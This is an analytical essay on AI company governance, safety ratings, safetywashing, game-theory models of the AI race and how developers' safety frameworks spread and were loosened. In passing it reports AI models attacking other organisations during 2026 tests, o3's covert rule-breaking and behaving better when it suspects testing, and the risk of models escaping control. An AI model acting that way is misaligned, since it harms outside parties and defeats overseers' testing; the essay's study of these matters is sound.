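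Benefit corporation status permits directors to favour safety more than it requires them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors weigh safety against other interests, and courts usually accept a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest. Someone who holds no shares cannot sue the company under this duty, even if its AI system harmed them. Companies can also give up the status, as Musk's xAI did in 2024 after registering as a benefit corporation in Nevada.

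Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors and can also remove them. It cannot dismiss Amodei directly, but it could appoint directors who would. It does not approve individual training runs or releases.

By TheZvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so it could lose a disagreement with them about a dangerous model. The founders hold a narrow voting majority through a single "Class F" share. Employees have "Class E" shares, which carry votes only on special matters. The number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock the employees have pledged to charity. TheZvi also judged that the trustees make the trust look more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

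The trust should gain influence as founders leave, because the Class E and Class F shares will eventually expire. Until then, the founders have strong influence over the company's governance. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from some rules about independent directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominations and governance committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

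The votes held by Anthropic's founders protect them from shareholders who want faster growth but do not commit them to safety. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those at other founder-controlled companies. Zuckerberg has used his freedom from shareholder pressure to build what he wants at Meta, and he opposes a common pace for the industry.

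OpenAI's managers also answer to a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the Foundation, which owned about 26% of the company at the time but appoints all its directors and can replace them. The Foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release. OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, including that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security. Because those officials are outside the company, the commitments are harder to abandon quietly. But nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began, so the Foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

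A board can have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive but be unable to keep the company together without him. In November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that then controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Almost all of the company's roughly 770 employees, many of whom expected to sell shares at a high valuation, threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Anthropic's trust could face the same problem, because the company's founders are popular with staff who own valuable shares. The trust is not known to have overruled the founders so far.

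### Outside ratings

Few customers or job candidates have time to read a company's charter and safety framework, but ratings can give them some of the same information. One example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that organised a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on 35 indicators from public documents and a questionnaire sent to the companies. Eight outside experts then graded eight developers in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing.

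| Developer | Overall grade, December 2025 | Score (an A is worth 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 |
| xAI | D | 1.17 |
| Z.ai | D | 1.12 |
| Meta | D | 1.10 |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 |

The top three companies scored far above the rest, but Anthropic and OpenAI scored so close together that slightly different weights might reverse their order. No company received higher than a D for existential safety, which includes its plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A buyer could therefore use the index to avoid the weakest developers, but not to find one the experts considered safe.

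The experts could judge only what companies had published or were willing to tell them. That favours a developer that writes good policies over one that takes equal care without describing it. It also gives companies a reason to write documents for the graders. The grades came out months before the break-ins of 2026, in which models from all three top developers attacked other organisations during tests. The break-ins do not prove that the ranking was wrong, because the lower-ranked companies may have had similar incidents that they missed or did not disclose.

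Raters also disagree with each other. SaferAI, a French non-profit that grades companies' risk management, gave Anthropic 35% and OpenAI 33% in July 2025, which matches the index's order. But it put Meta, at 22%, slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 20%. SaferAI measured a narrower set of practices than the index did, so a company's rank depends partly on which practices the rater counts.

### Safetywashing

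A developer can also look safer by choosing a flattering test. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named for the practice of presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. The paper gave each of dozens of language models a capability score based on standard tests, then measured how closely those scores tracked the models' results on safety tests. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. A developer could raise its score on such a test by building a more capable model, without doing any safety work.

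Results differed on some other tests. On a test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous, so a developer would have to do specific safety work to improve its result. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report how closely scores on a safety test correlate with capability. When the correlation is high, a higher score is poor evidence that the developer took more care than its rivals. The test can still be useful, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users.

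*Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that only 16% used statistical methods to compare results, so small differences between developers' scores may be due to chance. Many of the tests also claimed to measure concepts that have no agreed definition, such as harmlessness.

Test results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that new training had cut the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it might be being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. OpenAI published this caveat with the result, although a company interested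 only in a good score would have had reason to omit it.

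## Why one developer's restraint is hard to sustain

Even a developer that intends to keep its promises may find this hard, because its rivals are free to go faster. Whether it can keep them depends partly on how those rivals respond. Economists study such problems as games, in which each player's result depends on what the others choose.

### Two games with different answers

Suppose two developers face the same choice between being careful and racing. The table uses invented numbers to show what one of them gets.

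| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 8 | 3 |
| Developer races | 10 | 5 |

The two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that races gets 10 instead of 8 if its rival is careful, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival also races. Each does better by racing in both cases, so both race and get 5, although both would get 8 if they were both careful.

Now suppose that a developer racing alone might cause a catastrophe that would harm it too, and that this risk lowers its payoff from 10 to 7. A developer now does better by being careful if its rival is careful, but still does better by racing if its rival races. Both mutual care and mutual racing are therefore stable, because neither developer gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.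 With these numbers, a developer should be careful only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to be careful too.

The right policy depends on which game describes the competition between developers. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by breaking an agreement, so someone has to punish violations. If it is a stag hunt, developers mainly need proof that their rivals are keeping their word, so inspections might be enough.

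*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, works out when the race becomes a stag hunt instead. A player gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligent AI. A player that builds it alone gains *W* if it is safe and loses *D* if it causes a disaster, which happens with probability *p*. The expected value of building alone is (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is negative when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the risk exceeds 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Some AI executives already put the risk that high, according to the essay.

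However, the answer depends on whose losses count. An executive may consider everyone's death far more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A company that counts only profit can lose no more than its own value, while winning might multiply that value. The company could therefore face a prisoner's dilemma even if its executives would face a stag hunt based on what they personally fear.

Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In their model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and each chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The chance of disaster depends on the winner's choice. Teams cut back on safety to finish first, and having more teams or more hostility between them can make disaster more likely. Knowing one another's abilities can also raise the risk, because a team that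 learns it has a close rival will see that a small cut in safety could decide the race.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or exceed people at a wide range of tasks. When more firms compete, more resources go to speed and the risk of doom rises. If the market is large enough, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, so a chief executive could sincerely fear AGI and still build it. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival anyway, so it may as well try to win.

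### When rivals can watch and respond

Developers in the two-firm game choose once, but real companies can observe one another and change speed. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when that ability would lead two firms that care only about profit to slow down without government intervention.

In the model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to one. A safety threshold, the level of capability that society can handle, rises at a steady speed *g*, which is slower than a firm's top speed. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either firm is above it, a disaster could happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or grows as the leading firm moves further above the threshold.

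A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when they advance together. They can race at full speed or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as the threshold. Their choice depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous a race would be.

| Effective hazard | What can last | Range if *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1 |
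|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not racing in all circumstances | Above 1 |

When the hazard is low, each firm earns more if both race than if both pace. Neither would want to sign an agreement to slow down, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders might still want the firms to slow down, because the firms count only their own lost profits and not the harm a disaster would do to others.

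When the hazard is in the middle range, the firms face something like a stag hunt, and a leader gains from restraint only if its rival responds with restraint. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where the effective hazard is 0.9, their formulas give each of two level firms a value of 0.400 for pacing together and 0.345 for racing together, relative to its starting profit. But a leader facing a rival that always races would get slightly less by slowing down until the rival caught up (0.340) than by racing throughout (0.345).

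The threat of a future race can persuade a rival to match a firm's restraint. Each firm holds back as long as the other does, and if either cheats, both race from then on. This works only if the firms start early enough. If they are already far above the safety threshold, they prefer to race, because waiting for the threshold to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and staying in danger for too long.

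This threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not learn about a breakthrough until months later. By then, a firm that raced in secret has a lead that its rival cannot close. In the same example, with the hazard fixed at 0.9 whenever a firm is above the threshold, a firm would get 0.417 from racing if its rival never noticed, compared with 0.400 from pacing. Complete secrecy therefore turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

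A short delay does less damage, because a firm that races in secret soon faces a rival that races too. Lowering the hazard from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the longest delay the firms can tolerate by about two thirds. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from revealing their internal progress, for example to embedded evaluators.

This appears to contradict Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information to cut safety but not to punish a team that cheats. Transparency can help only if developers can respond when they learn that a rival has cheated.

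Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms spend on it. They also do not estimate the real hazard, so their theory cannot show which of the three ranges today's developers are in.

### How much faster developers go when they race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up AI development in one hypothetical scenario. The scenario covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their computing power, giving a fixed 5% to safety research and splitting the rest between capability research and customers. A slower takeoff gives them more time to learn about safety before their models become most dangerous. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy what all three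 stand to gain.

Two forces make the developers go faster than they would choose together. The first is competition for a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the prize over that rival by 2.5. The second is the hazard externality, the part of the risk from a developer's speed that falls on others. With three developers, two thirds of the benefit of one developer's caution goes to its rivals.

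Gan compares the forces by asking how much a month's delay must reduce the total risk before a developer will accept it. If all three developers slow down together, none falls behind and each loses only 0.25% of its expected value by waiting, so a risk reduction of 0.25% is enough. A developer that slows down alone loses another 2.5% because it is less likely to win the prize, for a total of 2.75%. It also gets only a third of the safety that a joint slowdown would bring, because the danger from its rivals remains. It therefore slows down only if a joint delay would reduce the risk by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the reduction the three would require if they acted together.

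The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both forces. A common rule, which binds every developer at once, removes both. The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for the length of the takeoff.

| Case | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
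| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The figures in the first row are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed the 50%, and then made the contest just strong enough for racing developers to choose that share. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race this fast, and how slowly the same developers would go under a common rule. It does not show that they will race this fast.

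Even with a research share of 0.06%, developers in the model use more than three times as much computing power for research after 69 months as racing developers did at the start. This is because total computing power doubles every six months, so it grows nearly 3,000-fold over that time. A milder rule that delayed the end of the takeoff by at most a year would still leave a 47% chance of catastrophe.

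The share of the danger that Gan attributes to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Removing the externality first cuts it to 33%, which leaves 39% of the reduction for the contest. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. The contest increases what a developer loses by delaying a month, and the externality then triples the risk reduction that the developer requires to accept the delay. Gan averages the two shares and attributes 65% to the contest.

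The split also depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share falls to 44%, so the externality matters more. A common rule would still lower the risk to about 4%. If the chance is below about 12%, no contest can explain why developers would choose the assumed 50%, because the externality and ordinary impatience would already push them beyond it. Gan cites surveys in which the typical AI researcher put the risk at 5% to 10%, below that threshold. But those surveys weren't about a full-speed takeoff, so the right figure for the model is probably higher. A contest also can't explain the choice if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months.

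The model depends most on the assumption that time makes AI safer. Gan set the rate of safety learning so that a year's pause at the start would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. Those figures were a judgement in the AI Futures Project's example. If developers learned nothing about safety over time, slowing down would only prolong their exposure to danger, and even a common rule would not slow them.

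Racing also reduces the benefit of more productive safety research. If that research were 25% more productive and developers kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But the added safety gives racing developers a reason to speed up, so the risk would fall only to 66%. For the same reason, rules that cover only safety practices, such as the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, would barely change developers' incentive to race.

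### What restraint costs the developer that shows it

If one developer in Gan's model alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. By Gan's formula, the restrained developer arrives about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about 1%.

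Gan's payoff formula also shows who would gain from that restraint. In the next table, a developer that is certain to survive but has no chance of winning the prize has a payoff of 1. Restrained developers use 0.06% of their computing power for research, while racing developers use 50%, or 35% when only one of the three holds back.

| Developers that hold back | Value of each restrained developer | Value of each racing developer |
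|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.48 |
| One | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| Two | 0.54 | 2.24 |
| All three | 1.59 | – |

When one developer holds back alone, it loses about a fifth of its expected value, while each rival's value more than doubles. Whatever its rivals do, a developer gets more by racing than by holding back, even though the three together would gain most if they all held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, although by the LessWrong essay's reasoning a 75% chance of catastrophe would usually produce a stag hunt. One reason for the difference is that the chance of catastrophe is much lower with a single racer than with three, about 40% in this calculation. Another is that a company in Gan's model loses only its own value in a catastrophe.

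A small sacrifice is much easier to bear. If a developer fell six weeks behind two rivals, as Anthropic might after delaying its next model, its chance of winning the prize would fall from about 33% to 31%. Its expected value would fall by about 4%, before counting any gain in safety. A developer could make that sacrifice for its reputation, or in the hope that its rivals would follow, but could not keep doing so indefinitely.

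Economists disagree about whether rivals would slow down if one developer did. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors argue that rivals should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what a surviving loser keeps, and by speeding up if it is small. With the parameter values Gan uses, a small slowdown has almost no effect on rivals.

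The model also predicts a higher chance of catastrophe when more developers compete. Two racing developers would put 11% of their computing power into research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four or five would put in 95%, the most the model allows, with an 81% chance. These figures assume that adding a developer does not itself add danger. By reducing the number of developers, a merger could make the race safer, though it would also leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology.

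Gan's most surprising result is that the contest would disappear if all three developers published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. One developer's extra research would bring forward everyone's arrival and raise everyone's danger in the same proportion. Each developer would then strike the same balance between speed and danger as under a common rule, and research would fall to the same 0.06%.

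In practice, publication would fall well short of this. Developers could publish late or keep their best findings private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they released. The model also leaves out the risk that people might misuse published findings, which is a large part of Amodei's case against open models. Letting an evaluator see how far a rival has advanced, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, reveals much less than sharing the research with the rival.

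### An experiment with 172 pairs

The models assume that companies calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they race for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing against one other company for technological supremacy, and earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5.

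In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved them one and a half steps and earned more points in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. But winners risked a setback that would wipe out all their points from the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

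Two players who always chose safety would earn 59 points each in a game of nine rounds, the expected length. Two who never chose it would expect 61 points if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Players had an incentive to be slightly less safe than their rival, because one unsafe round against someone who was always safe would win the whole prize, for an expected 99 points even at a maximum risk of 90%.

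Players chose unsafe development 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that players would choose it less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found practically no difference (an effect of 0.03 standard deviations). They had also expected a player's general appetite for risk to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

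The 10% group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added that group later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Players responded more clearly to each other. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had done so in the previous round. In the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, this effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

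The evidence is weaker for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. Trailing players were significantly more likely to choose unsafe development in only one of four versions of the main analysis, and only after a round in which both players had been safe. After their original predictions failed, the researchers looked for this pattern and for the response to rivals, so both findings need confirmation in a new experiment.

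The setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment tested how people respond to competition but not how they act when their risks could harm others. Its players were also competing for a few pounds in a session of about 20 minutes, whereas a company's directors have advisers, months to decide and far more to lose.

### Customers, staff and governments

These models leave out customers who would pay for safety. In Gan's model, racing developers devote 45% of their computing power to customers but earn nothing from it. Under the common rule that share would rise to almost 95%, so counting the revenue could make slowing down more attractive. But customers also pay for better AI, which would arrive later if developers slowed down. Anthropic's sales kept growing after it weakened its safety framework and disclosed Claude's break-ins, so customers probably don't yet reward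 public safety enough to change the kind of game the developers are in.

Staff might have more influence, because a developer that loses good researchers to a careful rival also loses the speed it hoped to gain by racing. Fudenberg and Koh cite July's "Pacing the Frontier" statement, which 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed, though signing a statement does not slow a developer down. In the two-firm game, if departures lowered a lone racer's payoff from 10 to below 8, mutual care would be stable even if the racer had no fear of catastrophe.

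Governments could make restraint easier or harder. A fine for the developer that caused an accident would make racing alone less attractive. Restrictions on the whole industry after one company's accident would also hurt its careful rivals, adding to the hazard externality. A government can also punish restraint directly, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused its terms. In the two-firm game, such a penalty would reduce the careful developer's payoff to below 3 when its rival races.

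## Whether rivals have copied or abandoned each other's commitments

In most models of the AI race, a developer that slows down alone mainly helps its rivals. Amodei's "race to the top" argument is that a careful company can lead its rivals to become more careful too, even without an agreement. Developers have published, revised and sometimes dropped safety commitments since 2023, so his argument can now be compared with what they did.

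### The premises of the race to the top

The argument depends on the careful company staying at or near the frontier. A laboratory with weak models could adopt excellent rules, but few customers or researchers would leave a leading developer for it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic already believed it had to build advanced models to lead on safety. In his October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, which TheZvi reproduced, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. In a note to his November essay, he acknowledged that they still work to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

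The careful company must also make its safety practices visible, because rivals cannot copy practices they don't know about, and job candidates cannot consider them when choosing an employer. By this argument, Anthropic has a reason to publish its safety methods and risk analyses even when competitors benefit.

Rivals must also feel pressure to match the commitments they see. Amodei expects that pressure to come from recruits, customers and the media, and compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it results from many separate choices. There is little evidence so far that customers exert this pressure, but a few employees have given up a great deal over safety.

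Matching a rival's safety commitments makes models safer only if the company also changes how it builds and tests them. A company could satisfy recruits by publishing a policy similar to its competitor's and then carry on as before.

Even if all these premises are true, they don't establish Amodei's conclusion that a company like Anthropic can make AI safer overall than it would be without the company. Anthropic also competes on capability, which could speed up AI development, so the conclusion holds only if the extra care it inspires in rivals outweighs any extra speed.

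### Whether a careful company speeds up the race

Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic causes its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks the world gets too little safety to make up for the added speed. He also points out that if a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits, it has less reason to lead. Anthropic publicly took the opposite view after the White House Accord, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei later said the company could have handled that remark better.

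The launch of ChatGPT supports the critics. The journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI hurried to release it partly because of rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Anthropic was withholding its chatbot from the public at the time. If the report is right, the chatbot still sped up OpenAI's release, and ChatGPT's success then pushed Google and Meta to invest far more in language models.

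Defenders can reply that someone would soon have released a similar chatbot anyway. That can't be tested, but Gan's model of the race gives a rough idea of how much good a new developer's example might have to do. In the model, adding a third racing developer to two others raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, so the newcomer's example would have to cut the risk by about 30% to offset its entry. The reduction needed in reality could be much smaller, because Anthropic's founders might otherwise have stayed at OpenAI and helped it go faster.

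### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to test its models for dangerous capabilities and to pause if those capabilities exceeded its ability to keep the models safe. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* called Anthropic's policy the first of its kind and said that other leading companies "followed suit".

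That order fits a race to the top, but governments were also pressing companies to publish safety frameworks. The British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI's framework appeared the month after the summit. On 21 May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind had published its own four days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the month of the Paris summit.

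*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study from the British non-profit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), lists 13 organisations that had published a framework by October 2025 (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025). Only ten of the 16 Seoul signatories are on that list. Several large companies thus published in response to a public deadline, but those that did not faced no penalty.

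The timing suggests that governments influenced the later frameworks more than customers or recruits did. But Anthropic may have influenced the governments. In Seoul the companies agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. These commitments closely resemble Anthropic's 2023 policy. A company's example can therefore spread because officials use it as a template, even if no rival fears losing staff. Since January 2026 a California law, which Anthropic supported, has required large developers to publish a framework, so publishing one is no longer evidence that a developer is voluntarily matching its rivals.

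### Copying the form and copying the substance

A developer that publishes a framework similar to its rival's has copied only the form of the rival's promise. A better test of the race to the top is whether a developer made a sacrifice that it would not have made without its framework.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Williams and colleagues note that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that the model might help someone make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, which it treated as highly capable in biology. Both companies applied safeguards before they had proof of danger, as their frameworks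 allowed. OpenAI may have acted because its model had reached a similar level of ability, not because Anthropic had gone first.

By then Anthropic had loosened another part of its policy. In 2023 it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests to warn that a model was approaching ASL-4. When Claude Opus 4 came out, Anthropic had published general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up document on its website, but not in the main summary of revisions. Rivals that copied the original policy were therefore following a standard that Anthropic had already relaxed.

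The existing frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not prevent the break-ins of 2026, when the companies' models attacked other organisations during tests. Calvin complained that Anthropic's newer "frontier compliance framework", which supplements its main policy, has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

Rivals can also copy each other's contract terms. After criticism, OpenAI added surveillance limits to its Pentagon agreement that brought it closer to what Anthropic had asked for, as the race-to-the-top theory predicts. But the pressure came from an unusually public dispute about spying and weapons, and few safety practices attract that much attention.

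### Clauses that refer to rivals

Several frameworks let a developer consider its rivals' models when deciding how much protection its own model needs. The reasoning relies on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. If criminals can already get the same help from another company's model, strict safeguards on a new one may prevent little harm.

The table shows how six companies treated rivals' models or other available tools in October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues. For Microsoft and Amazon, the comparison with competitors is implied more than stated.

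| Developer | First framework | When it added the comparison | What it allowed or considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | For emergencies only in 2023, more broadly in October 2024 | Lower safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 | Adjusted safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
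| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025 | Adjusted security if similar public models have weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | February 2025 | Whether this particular model is essential to a catastrophe |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | February 2025 | Added capability compared with available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | February 2025 | Added help beyond public research and existing tools |

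These exceptions to the companies' promises spread in much the same way as the frameworks. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind added one in February 2025, and OpenAI added one in April 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have copied Anthropic, or all three may have been reacting to stronger competition.

OpenAI's exception is stricter than Anthropic's. Anthropic said that it might lower its safeguards "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and promised to acknowledge the total danger and press the US government to act. To lower its own safeguards, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm what its rival had done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Google DeepMind wrote that its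 security recommendations would "only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them".

Such clauses can help developers stay cautious. A developer may be willing to promise more if it knows it won't be held to the promise when a rival cheats. A commitment that takes effect only if rivals match it, or lapses if they don't, can also discourage cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms hold back because each knows that breaking the arrangement would lead the other to race.

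But the framework clauses differ from that arrangement because they let a developer reduce its safeguards when a rival has weaker ones, without requiring it to improve them when a rival has stronger ones. Matching a rival's weaker safeguards is also a poor punishment, because if one company weakens its protection against biological weapons and another does the same in response, the public suffers much more than the first company does. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework came closer to a commitment that could have raised standards, because it made adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September.

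Standards could fall if developers only need stronger safeguards than their weakest rival. Suppose three developers have safeguards rated 10, 9 and 8, and a fourth offers an equally capable model with safeguards rated 4. The first three could all drop to 5. If the fourth then dropped to 2, the others could drop to 3. OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than its rival would not prevent this, although its separate condition on overall risk might. Williams and colleagues warn that the least responsible company could thus set the standard for the whole industry. They find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths.

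Developers would also struggle to determine whether a clause applies. They would need to know how capable a rival's model is, how well the rival protects it, and whether weakening their own safeguards would add to the total danger. Developers do not disclose all their safeguards, and some have trouble evaluating their own models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, which shows that rivals can learn more by cooperating. But a company that wants to save money could still misjudge the evidence.

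Releasing a risky model can increase the total danger even if another model is equally risky. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful health advice, become more common as more people use poorly protected models. A terrorist may not know which model has the weakest safeguards and may try the most famous one. Criminals can also combine models with different strengths. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could roughly double the risk that at least one escapes.

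Standards can also fall slowly. If ten decisions by different companies each increased the total danger by 3%, it would be about 34% higher, although no single decision looked alarming. But companies have one legal reason to be cautious about using these clauses. A developer that had identified a danger in writing and then weakened its protection would struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

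### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which dropped the unilateral promise to pause. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It relied on published risk reports and on "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which Tech Trenches describes as public goals that the company grades itself against. Anthropic still said it would delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but in a close race it might not have one.

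Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world would not become safer if one company stopped while the others continued. He described the change as a renewed commitment to safety. In his October reply to Calvin, Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility.

Calvin included the new policy in his list of complaints. Tech Trenches accepted Kaplan's logic but concluded gloomily that the industry's strongest commitment had disappeared once it became a disadvantage, without anyone needing to lie or act foolishly. The site also noted that investors had valued Anthropic at around $4 billion when the company made the promise and at $380 billion when it dropped it. The site did not claim that money caused the change, though the higher valuation meant that a long pause would have cost shareholders far more.

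Kaplan's reasoning also weakens the case for a race to the top. If a careful company's example changes its rivals' behaviour, a unilateral pause should do some good by encouraging them to pause too. Anthropic evidently did not expect its rivals to follow. Its example may still spread practices that let a company stay at the frontier, such as publishing test results. In the same week that February, Anthropic accepted the loss of its federal business over its limits on military use, but those limits did not require it to train its models more slowly.

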